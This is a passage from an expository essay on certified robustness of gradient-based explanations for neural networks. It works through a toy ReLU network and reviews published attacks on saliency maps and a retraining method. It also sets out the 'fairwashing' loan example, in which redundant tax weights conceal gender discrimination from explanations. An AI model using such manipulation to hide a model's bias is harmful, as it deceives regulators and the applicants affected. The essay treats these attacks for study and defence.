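# Certified robustness of gradient-based explanations, and what it means for trust

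## Gradient explanations, small changes and certificates

A gradient-based explanation of a neural network's output is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and people usually view the list as an image where bright spots mark the pixels the output is most sensitive to. For a loan application, the features are things like income, age and existing debt. Engineers use such explanations to debug and monitor models, and regulators have considered requiring explanations for automated decisions. Gradient-based explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are computed after training and don't make the network itself any simpler.

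These numbers can change a great deal when the input changes by an amount no one would notice, or when someone slightly alters the network's weights and biases. Research on certified robustness tries to guarantee a limit on that change. A certificate here is a proof that the explanation for one input cannot change by more than a stated amount under any of a stated set of allowed changes, including those no one has tried.

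### Forward and backward passes

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of biases $b$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation, to every result. For an input $x$ and $K$ layers, the forward pass is

$$z^{(0)} = x, \qquad \zeta^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \sigma(\zeta^{(k)}).$$

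The ReLU, a common activation, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and no biases:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$
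$$z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + 3z_2), \quad z_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1 + 2z_2),$$
$$y_1 = z_3, \quad y_2 = -2z_3 - z_4.$$

For the input (1, 0.95), $z_1$ is 1.95 and $z_2$ is 0.05, so $z_3$ is 2.1. $z_4$ is zero because its argument is negative. The scores are 2.1 and −4.2, and the network predicts the first class.

The backward pass applies the chain rule to the same layers in reverse order. Training relies on it to find how the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that measures how wrong the output is, depends on each weight. Carried all the way back to the input, it gives something else:

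$$d^{(K)} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z^{(K)}}, \qquad d^{(k-1)} = (W^{(k)})^{\top}\left(\sigma'(\zeta^{(k)}) \odot d^{(k)}\right), \qquad v = d^{(0)} = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x)),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $v$ is the input gradient. To explain a particular class, one puts that class's score in the place of the loss. For a ReLU the derivative $\sigma'$ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so the result depends on which units the forward pass happened to switch on.

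In the small network, the explanation of $y_1$ at (1, 0.95) is the input gradient (4, −2), so the score rises with $x_1$ and falls half as fast with $x_2$. The units $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are all on, and $z_3$ receives $z_1$ with weight 1 and $z_2$ with weight 3. The feature $x_1$ enters both $z_1$ and $z_2$ with weight 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. The feature $x_2$ enters $z_1$ with weight 1 and $z_2$ with weight −1, which gives 1 − 3 = −2.

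If $x_2$ rises from 0.95 to 1.05, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ turns negative and $z_2$ switches off. The score falls only from 2.1 to 2.05, and the prediction stays the same. But the input gradient is now (1, 1), so the two features appear to be equally important and to push the score the same way. Networks used in practice contain thousands of units that switch like this, and an attacker can look for the ones that change the explanation.

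### Reading the gradient as importance

The case for treating these numbers as importance starts from a linear model. If the score is $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is the weight $w_i$, and a feature with a large weight counts for more. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this to deep image classifiers with a first-order Taylor expansion. Close to a given image, the score is roughly a linear function whose weights are the entries of the input gradient. They also interpreted the pixels with the largest gradients as those that need to change least to affect the score most.

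Their saliency map shows the magnitude of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels, and takes a single backward pass to compute. They used maps from a network trained only on image labels to locate objects in a 2013 competition, and reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the objects' positions. The maps therefore carry information about where an object is, but this result doesn't show that each bright pixel matters to the score.

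Gradient explanations are older than deep image classifiers. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single decision by the gradient of the predicted class probability. The sign of each entry gives the direction of a feature's influence, and its magnitude gives the strength of that influence. In one example, which separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, the explanation vectors distinguished *setosa* by its smaller petals and *virginica* by its larger ones. A ranking of features over the whole dataset would show only that petal size matters.

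A linear model has the same weights everywhere, so its gradient is the same at every input. A deep model's gradient can change from one input to another. The Taylor argument shows that a linear approximation is good near the input, but not how near. In the small network above, the approximation at (1, 0.95) fails once $x_2$ has moved by 0.05.

### Explanations built from the gradient

Several well-known methods start from the input gradient and modify it. Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the value of the feature:

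$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear model this product is the feature's contribution to the score, whereas the gradient alone is only a rate. The products add up to the model's output, relative to its output at zero, if the model is linear or is a ReLU network without biases. In the small network, for example, they are 4 and −1.9, which sum to the score of 2.1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that this holds only for linear models, which is slightly too strict. It generally fails for ReLU networks with biases. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if black has the value 0, the method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

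Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as an all-black image, to the actual input:

$$\left(x_i - x'_i\right)\int_0^1 g_i\big(p(t)\big)\, dt, \qquad p(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x,$$

where $g_i$ is the $i$-th entry of the gradient of $f$, and $p(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input.

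The motivating example for integrated gradients is the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Integrated gradients multiplies the change in $x$ from a baseline of 0 by the average gradient along the way, which gives 2 × ½ = 1 and credits the whole change in output to $x$. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, but they depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½, and with baseline (1, 0), $x_2$ receives the full 1.

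SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with fresh random noise:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, because raw saliency maps look speckled and they suspected that derivatives fluctuating over tiny distances were the cause. If six in ten noisy copies of (1, 0.95) fall on the side where $z_2$ is on, the small network's smoothed explanation is 0.6 × (4, −2) + 0.4 × (1, 1) = (2.8, −0.8), and it changes gradually as the input moves instead of jumping. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible improvement beyond about 50 copies. Their evidence was mostly visual because no one had a correct map to compare against. Sarpong and Commey note that the average estimates the exact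 gradient of a different function, the original model blurred by the noise. An explanation of the blurred model may not hold for the original model, which made the prediction.

### A failed attack and a proof

Suppose both features of the small network can vary between 0.9 and 1.1, and someone wants to know how far the explanation can change. One approach is to attack it. The attacker starts at (1, 0.95), finds the direction that changes the explanation fastest, and steps that way. But the input gradient is (4, −2) everywhere on that side of the line $x_1 = x_2$, so the attacker has no slope to follow and the search ends with the explanation unchanged. The explanation is still fragile despite the failed attack, because (1, 1) is a short step away.

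A proof has to cover every input in the square. Throughout the square, $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 1.8, so $z_1$ and $z_3$ are always on, while $z_2$ may be on or off. The first entry of the gradient therefore lies between 1 and 4, and the second between −2 and 1. No attack limited to the square can move the gradient outside these ranges.

A bound is sound if no allowed change can violate it, even if it is wider than the true range. For the first entry, "between 1 and 4" is exact, "between 0 and 5" is sound but loose, and "between 2 and 4" is unsound, so it proves nothing. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness for predictions, describes attacks and proofs as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides. The worst case is at least as bad as any successful attack and at most as bad as the certificate allows.

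Li and colleagues report that exact verification of predictions is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Most practical methods therefore compute bounds that are sound but not exact. When such a method fails to certify an input, either a damaging change exists or the bound was too loose to rule one out. Other methods give probabilistic guarantees, which hold with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9%.

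### From predictions to explanations

The demand for proofs came from a neighbouring field, where a run of defences against adversarial examples had failed. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered imperceptibly so that a neural network misclassifies them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, leaving out those that came with proofs. Seven of the nine seemed to work because they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient, for instance by adding randomness or a step that has no derivative. Some defences, for example, passed the image through a non-differentiable filter before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues ran the filter as normal on the forward pass but treated it as if it left the image unchanged on the backward pass, which gave them a usable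 gradient. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more published defences, even though the defenders had tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence. Athalye and colleagues had already pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does. Researchers use certified methods to try to show this. By 2018 they could prove, for small networks, that no change within a given range would alter a prediction, and could train networks to make such proofs easier.

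Research on explanations followed the same pattern a little later. After attacks on gradient explanations appeared, defenders tried smoother activation functions, penalties on the curvature of the network's output, and training on attacked examples. This work continues in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which looks for a way to reduce curvature with less computation. Such defences can help in practice, but as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, they have no theoretical guarantee.

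In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) extended certification from predictions to explanations. They argued that existing defences of explanations should not be relied on, because similar measures had failed to protect predictions from determined attackers. This analogy does not show that any particular defence is broken, but it does explain why passing the known attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Earlier certification methods could follow a range of inputs through the network and stop at the output, because a prediction depends only on the forward pass. Wicker and colleagues added the backward pass, following a range of inputs or parameters forward and then back to obtain a box that contains every input gradient an attacker could produce. The bounds are sound but not exact, so the box may also contain gradients that no attacker could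 produce. They describe the result as, to their knowledge, the first formal certification of explanation robustness for general neural networks.

The abstract of *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, which kept its wording when the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023, cautiously describes post-hoc explanations as "sometimes said to help engender trust in their outputs". The introduction goes further and suggests that certificates can give users, developers and regulators "a heightened sense of trust". Kwiatkowska and Zhang, who want provable guarantees for high-stakes decisions, also warn that people naturally trust automation too much. A certificate proves that an explanation will not change much under certain alterations, but this may only make people feel surer of the network without giving them a better reason to rely on it.

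## Why small changes to inputs or parameters alter an explanation

The small network's explanation jumped from (4, −2) to (1, 1) because a single unit switched off. Explanations of any ReLU network can jump this way. For a fixed pattern of units that are on and off, each layer multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so the network is a linear function of its input and its gradient is constant. The inputs that share one pattern fill a region with flat sides. Where two regions meet, the score is continuous, but its slope usually changes abruptly. In the small network, the score of the first class is $4x_1 - 2x_2$ on one side of the line $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ on the other. Both formulas give 2 at the point (1, 1), so the score does not jump there even though the gradient does.

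The distance from an input to the nearest kink has a simple formula, which Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, derived. Within a region, the number $\zeta_j$ that unit $j$ receives is itself a linear function of the input. The unit therefore switches at a flat boundary, and the distance to that boundary is the size of $\zeta_j$ divided by the length of its gradient. The nearest kink is the smallest of these distances:

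$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|\zeta_j(x)|}{\|\nabla_x \zeta_j(x)\|_2}.$$

At (1, 0.95), the unit $z_2$ receives 0.05, and the gradient of that number is (1, −1), with length 1.41, so its boundary is 0.05/1.41 = 0.035 away. The boundaries of $z_3$, $z_4$ and $z_1$ are 0.47, 0.59 and 1.38 away. No change to the input shorter than 0.035 can therefore alter the explanation. A longer change may or may not alter it. If $z_4$ switched on, for instance, the explanation of $y_1$ would stay the same, because $y_1$ does not depend on $z_4$. A large network has thousands of these boundaries, so the nearest one is likely to be very close. Crossing it may change the gradient only slightly, but even a small change to the input can cross many boundaries.

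When a small change to the input of a ReLU network crosses a kink, where a unit switches on or off, the gradient can jump by a fixed amount however small the change is. The network's score, by contrast, changes at most in proportion to the size of the input change. Sarpong and Commey conclude from earlier attacks that a tiny change can shift a ReLU network's explanation by an arbitrarily large amount. This is too strong for the plain gradient of one fixed network, which can take only finitely many values because its units have finitely many on–off patterns.

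### Attacks on the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks that change the explanation without changing the predicted label. The attacker can change each pixel by at most a set amount, and searches within that limit for the image whose explanation differs most from the original's. One version lowers the importance of the pixels that ranked highest. Another moves the importance map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version increases importance in a region the attacker chooses. In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph as a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the bright area of the map moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

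A ReLU network gives this search no slope to follow, which is why the attack on the small network failed. Ghorbani and colleagues got around this by replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation, the softplus, while they searched for the change:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta t}\right).$$

A softplus unit fades out instead of switching off abruptly, and a larger $\beta$ makes the fade sharper and the curve closer to a ReLU. At (1, 0.95), the softplus gradient already changes slightly as $x_2$ rises, so the attacker can tell which way to change the input. Ghorbani and colleagues then tested the altered images on the original ReLU network, and the attacks still worked.

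"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested three explanation methods on a pre-trained network, using 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. The baseline was random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For all three methods, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels were still in the top 1,000 after the noise was added. Deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more, without changing any predicted label or much affecting the network's confidence.

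With random noise, the overlap between the thousand top-ranked pixels is somewhat below 30%, still far more than chance would give, because a thousand pixels are only about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that the noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only local pockets. This result shows that the rank of a single pixel is unreliable. The evidence that a map can point to a different part of the image comes from the deliberate attacks.

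Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, probably partly because it averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. If the input moves by $\eta$, the point a fraction $t$ of the way along that path moves only by $t\eta$ (*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, 2026), so the gradients near the baseline should change little.

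### The Hessian and the number of features

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility with a first-order approximation. Let $S$ be the score and $\delta$ the change to the input. Then

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

The matrix $H$, the Hessian, holds the rates at which each entry of the gradient changes with each feature. In a linear model it is zero and the explanation never changes. The simplest model with a Hessian that isn't zero applies one smooth nonlinear function $g$ to a weighted sum, $S = g(w^\top x)$. In this model every entry of the gradient changes by the same proportion,

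$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

An attacker who can change each feature by $\varepsilon$ makes $w^\top\delta$ largest by matching the sign of every weight, which gives $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over $d$ features, each weight is $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the sum is $\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so $w^\top\delta$ can reach about $388\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for a model with a single feature. Noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its signs are random and the contributions mostly cancel, so $w^\top\delta$ is typically about $\varepsilon$ however many features there are.

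Ghorbani and colleagues also found that explanations were harder to attack on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, than on ImageNet. The account predicts this, although the two experiments also used different networks.

The one-unit model shows how a large number of features helps an attacker, but it doesn't explain the rearranged maps. Every entry in its map changes by the same proportion, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues scaled each map to sum to one, which removes any such uniform change, and they measured changes in ranking. To reorder features, a network needs at least two units with different weights, like $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the small network.

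In the one-unit model, the change that disturbs the gradient most also disturbs the score most, so nobody could attack the explanation without affecting the prediction. In deeper networks, these two changes can differ. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the explanation fastest and the direction that changes the score fastest for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and report that the two directions can be orthogonal.

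### Choosing the explanation, and the curvature behind it

A later group gave the attacker control over the whole map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, started from an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$ and searched for an altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises

$$\left\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\right\|^2 + \gamma\left\|f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x)\right\|^2,$$

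where $h$ is the explanation, $f$ the network's output and $\gamma$ a number that sets how much the output matters. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. They too used softplus units during the search and checked the finished image on the ReLU network.

They ran the attack on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, using 100 random ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. These included the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the layers and divides it among the units that contributed to it. In each run the target was the explanation of another image, so a photograph of a dog, for example, ended up with the explanation of a photograph of a cat. For another image, the target was a picture of text stating that the explanation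 had been manipulated. No label changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Three other network architectures gave comparable results.

The inputs that have the same score as the original form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the score constant has to move along this surface, so the direction of the explanation changes only as fast as the surface bends. On a circle of radius 1, a step of length 0.01 along the circle turns the perpendicular by about half a degree. On a circle of radius 0.01, the same step turns it by 57 degrees.

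A surface in many dimensions can bend by a different amount in each direction, and geometers call these amounts the principal curvatures. For the gradient scaled to length 1, $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0).$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two inputs with the same score, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature, in absolute value, on the surface near $p$. The geodesic distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest route between them along the surface, $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights. The first inequality comes from adding up the turning along the route. The second holds because a softplus with a small $\beta$ has no sharp corners, which limits how tightly the surface can bend. As $\beta$ grows,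 the softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound grows without limit, which corresponds to the infinite curvature at a kink. Lowering $\beta$ tightens the bound, and Dombrowski and colleagues base a smoothing defence on this.

The bound depends as much on distance along the surface as on curvature. If the surface is heavily folded, two images that look identical can be far apart along it, and the bound then allows their explanations to differ completely.

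The gradient of the one-unit model never changes direction because the model's surfaces of equal score are flat and so have zero curvature. The theorem covers only softplus networks whose gradient does not shrink to zero nearby, and it assumes that the score stays exactly constant, whereas the attacks keep it approximately constant. It also gives an upper bound, so a large curvature permits a large change but does not guarantee one. The experiments show that large changes occur.

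### The network or the explanation method

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that saliency maps reveal a fragility in the network and are not themselves broken. An attack changes the input, and the new map correctly measures the network's sensitivity there. In the small network, the gradient is (4, −2) at (1, 0.95) and (1, 1) at (1, 1.05), and both are correct.

This is correct as a point about derivatives, but it is less reassuring for people who use the maps. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who chooses a biopsy site from a saliency map. If two scans that look identical lead to different sites, the doctor has learned something about the pixel values but very little about the tumour.

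Stability also depends on the explanation method, since some methods held up better than others on the same network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that this is true in general. In its experiments, stability depended on the method even among models with almost perfect predictive performance, and it concludes that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method or checking several. A certificate for the plain gradient therefore does not carry over to integrated gradients on the same network.

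### Changing the parameters

Changing the weights can also change an explanation, even when the input stays the same. The weights affect the gradient in two ways. The backward pass multiplies by them, and the forward pass uses them to determine which units are on. In the small network, if the weight that $z_2$ puts on $x_2$ changes from −1 to −1.06, the unit receives −0.007 at (1, 0.95) and switches off. The explanation of $y_1$ becomes (1, 1), just as it did when the input moved. The score falls from 2.1 to 1.95, but the prediction stays the same.

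A developer can adjust every weight at once, and may do so to hide a model's bias. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. Before showing the model to a regulator, the developer retrains it so that its explanations no longer reveal this, but leaves the bias in place.

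Heo and colleagues tried this on three ImageNet networks, continuing to train each one on the usual classification loss plus a penalty on its explanations. One penalty pushed every map to highlight the frame of the image, whatever the image contained. A second reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest in the original network, and a third moved the map's centre of mass. The penalties were applied to either LRP or Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map by using gradients to weight a late layer's activations. The table gives the share of 10,000 validation images on which the retraining succeeded, by thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose.

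| Aim of the retraining | Explanation attacked | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Highlight the frame | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Demote the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Demote the top pixels | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Move the centre | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Move the centre | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |

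Changing the network reduced its accuracy only slightly. Across these runs and the swapping runs described next, the share of images whose top prediction was right fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, and the share with the right class among the top five fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points. Because the change is in the network, it affects images the developer has never seen, whereas an attack on the input has to be repeated for each image.

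Heo and colleagues' more ambitious attempt, to make two classes exchange explanations, was less reliable. They used images that combined pictures of elephants and fire engines. With LRP, the exchange worked on about 95% of test images for VGG19 and about a third for ResNet50. On DenseNet121, it almost never worked with either method.

There is also less evidence for the plain gradient than for the other two methods. Heo and colleagues found the gradient maps too noisy to use in the penalty, so in these runs they only checked whether retraining that targeted another method also changed them. They checked this at a late layer, not at the pixels. Retraining networks to make LRP highlight the frame also made the gradient map highlight it on 67% to 88% of images. Retraining that targeted Grad-CAM did not affect the gradient maps of VGG19 or ResNet50.

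The retrained network's new explanation would be accurate if the network had really started to use the frame. Heo and colleagues checked for this kind of change in one case, a DenseNet121 whose top pixels they had demoted in Grad-CAM. They perturbed pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. When the order came from the original network's map, the curves for the two networks were almost the same, so in this case at least, the retrained network still relied on much the same pixels. The pixels ranked highest by the retrained network's own map mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

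### Directions that the data leave free

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that this is possible for any classifier, assuming the data lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, whose dimension $d$ is much smaller than the number of input features $D$. Real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. For example, most random arrays of pixels look like static, and the arrays that look like photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

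Training and testing use only inputs on this surface, so they determine how the classifier's score changes along the surface but not how it would change if the input left it. The gradient has $D$ entries and includes both kinds of change. Anders and colleagues show that there is always a smooth function that keeps the original function's values on the surface and has any slopes we choose perpendicular to it.

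The size of the remaining error follows in a few lines. Choose coordinates at a data point so that the first $d$ run along the surface and the other $D - d$ are perpendicular to it. The new classifier $\tilde g$ has to agree with the original $g$ in the first $d$ entries of the gradient, and in the rest it can match the target map $h^t$ exactly. After rescaling, all entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so no squared difference exceeds 1. The mean squared error is then

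$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\underbrace{\left(\nabla_i g - h^t_i\right)^2}_{\le\, 1} \;+\; \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\underbrace{\left(\nabla_i \tilde g - h^t_i\right)^2}_{=\,0} \;\le\; \frac{d}{D}.$$

If images of 784 pixels varied in only 14 independent ways, the error would be at most 14/784, or about 0.018. The two classifiers would give the same output on every image in the training and test sets, so no accuracy test could distinguish them.

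However, an average over all features can hide large errors in a few of them. If a target map has 20 bright pixels at 0.5 and 764 at zero, a completely blank map would differ from it by only 0.006 on the same measure, well within the bound. The theorem's strength lies more in its exact control over $D - d$ directions than in the figure $d/D$. The proof also shows only that a suitable function exists, and someone still has to find a network that approximates it.

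Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers on three standard datasets to reproduce an original network's outputs while producing explanations shaped like the number 42. The explanation maps scored about 0.8 on an index of structural similarity to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single retrained model could produce manipulated maps for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients methods.

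### A loan model with a redundant feature

Anders and colleagues also give a simple arithmetic example. A bank scores loan applicants on gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and on income, scaled to a similar size. The weights are 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. A woman with an income of 1 gets −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and a man with the same income gets 1.0. A logistic function turns the score into a probability. The gradient of the score is (0.9, 0.1), so the explanation makes the discrimination obvious.

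The bank now adds the tax each applicant has paid as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of income, so

$$0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax} = 0$$

for every applicant. Adding any multiple of this expression to the score changes nobody's result. If the bank adds it 1,000 times, the weights become 0.9 on gender, 0.1 + 400 = 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax. The woman's score is −0.9 + 400.1 − 400 = −0.8, exactly as before. But gender now accounts for 0.9 out of a total weight of 1,401, or less than 0.1%, and the explanation suggests a decision about money.

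Both gradients are correct, as they were in the attacks on inputs. The new one shows how the model's output would change if an applicant's tax changed but their income did not, although no such applicant exists. With a multiple of 1,000, a careful reader might notice two enormous weights that cancel each other, but the bank can use a smaller multiple. A multiple of 10 gives weights of 0.9, 4.1 and −10, which already reduces gender's share to 6%. Whether a certificate for small parameter changes would cover such a case depends partly on how far the weights have to move.

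Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that points away from the data, which in this example is the component along (0, 0.4, −1). The manipulated gradient (0.9, 400.1, −1000) then becomes roughly (0.9, 0.09, 0.03). The original model's gradient, which has a zero for tax, becomes the same vector, and gender again has the largest component. With real data, it is difficult to find the surface on which the data lie. For CIFAR-10, they had to train a separate network to estimate it, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe larger images as computationally demanding and challenging.

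Methods that do not use gradients have the same weakness if they test a model on artificial inputs. LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on altered copies of the input. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which the model discriminates against real people but shows no discrimination on the unrealistic inputs that these methods generate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports that the attack hid the discrimination from both methods on income prediction and on predicting reoffending, with little loss of accuracy. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) has since replicated the attack.

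### Newer models

The results from 2017 to 2020 come from one very simple loan model and image classifiers that are now old. Experiments from 2026 on audio, combined images and text, and time series show that the problem persists, but the measurements are more mixed than the stated conclusions imply.

Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, attacked three detectors of AI-generated music on 100 recordings. Their attack penalises any added sound that the music would not mask. The altered recordings had median scores between 3.8 and 4.4 on PESQ, an automated measure of sound quality that goes up to 4.5, compared with about 2.8 for a standard attack without this penalty. The detectors differed widely in mean rank, where a lower number means that the explanation is easier to manipulate. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer had a mean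 rank of 3.0, the convolutional VGGish 4.2 and SpecTTTra 7.8.

The size of the effect is unclear because ranks do not show how far the maps moved and the underlying score also rewards sound quality. Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that attention-based detectors are easier to steer than convolutional ones, but the most resistant detector in their ranking, SpecTTTra, is attention-based.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Their maps show how similar each image patch is to a piece of text, so they are not gradient explanations, although the attacker uses gradients to find the change. The attack altered no predicted probability by more than 0.004. The overlap between the top patches before and after the attack, measured as the number of shared patches divided by the number in either set,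 was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k.

For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.5 means that two thirds of the patches are the same, so between 60% and 70% of the top patches on ImageNet remained top patches after the attack, and more than 80% did on Flickr30k. The evidence that the attacker can steer the map is even weaker. Babadi and Karimipour reran the attack without the term meant to shift the explanation, and their table shows a lower overlap (0.72) than for the full attack (0.79), which is the opposite of what their text claims. Their experiments support the modest conclusion that CLIP's maps can change while its predictions stay almost constant.

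An attacker can also do the reverse and change the prediction while leaving the explanation unchanged. Anyone who relies on strange-looking explanations to detect tampering would miss such an attack. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered each series by up to 10% of its range, trying to produce a wrong label while keeping the explanation close to the original. They scored how well the two explanations matched from 0 to 1 and compared the attack with a standard one that targets only the label.

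On LowVar, a synthetic dataset, both attacks produced the chosen wrong label about 85% of the time. With integrated gradients, the fit was 0.545 for the new attack and 0.191 for the standard one. With TimeX++, an explanation method designed for time series, the fit was 0.845 for the new attack and 0.258 for the standard one. Random noise of the same size almost never produced the wrong label, and its fit with TimeX++ was 0.786, so the explanation of a successfully attacked series looked at least as normal as the explanation of a series with harmless noise. The new attack's advantage was much smaller on real heart recordings, where the fit with TimeX++ was 0.713 for the new attack and 0.639 for the standard one.

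## What is certified: the set of explanations within reach

Each of these attacks produced one altered explanation at a time, but a certificate has to cover every explanation an attacker could produce, so it needs a definition of that set. Wicker and colleagues define the set for changes to the input and, in a matching way, for changes to the parameters. Both definitions take the gradient as given and limit how far it can move. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods, including its own, that use verification to produce the explanation, for instance by finding which pixels of a 7 can change without the network classifying it as a 9.

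### A box of inputs

The attacker may pick any input in a box around the original input $x$. If feature $i$ can move up or down by at most $\varepsilon_i$, the box is $T = [x-\varepsilon,\, x+\varepsilon]$. The limits can differ between features, so a bank could let an applicant's income vary by 5% and hold their age fixed. Over this box, each entry of the input gradient has a smallest and a largest value:

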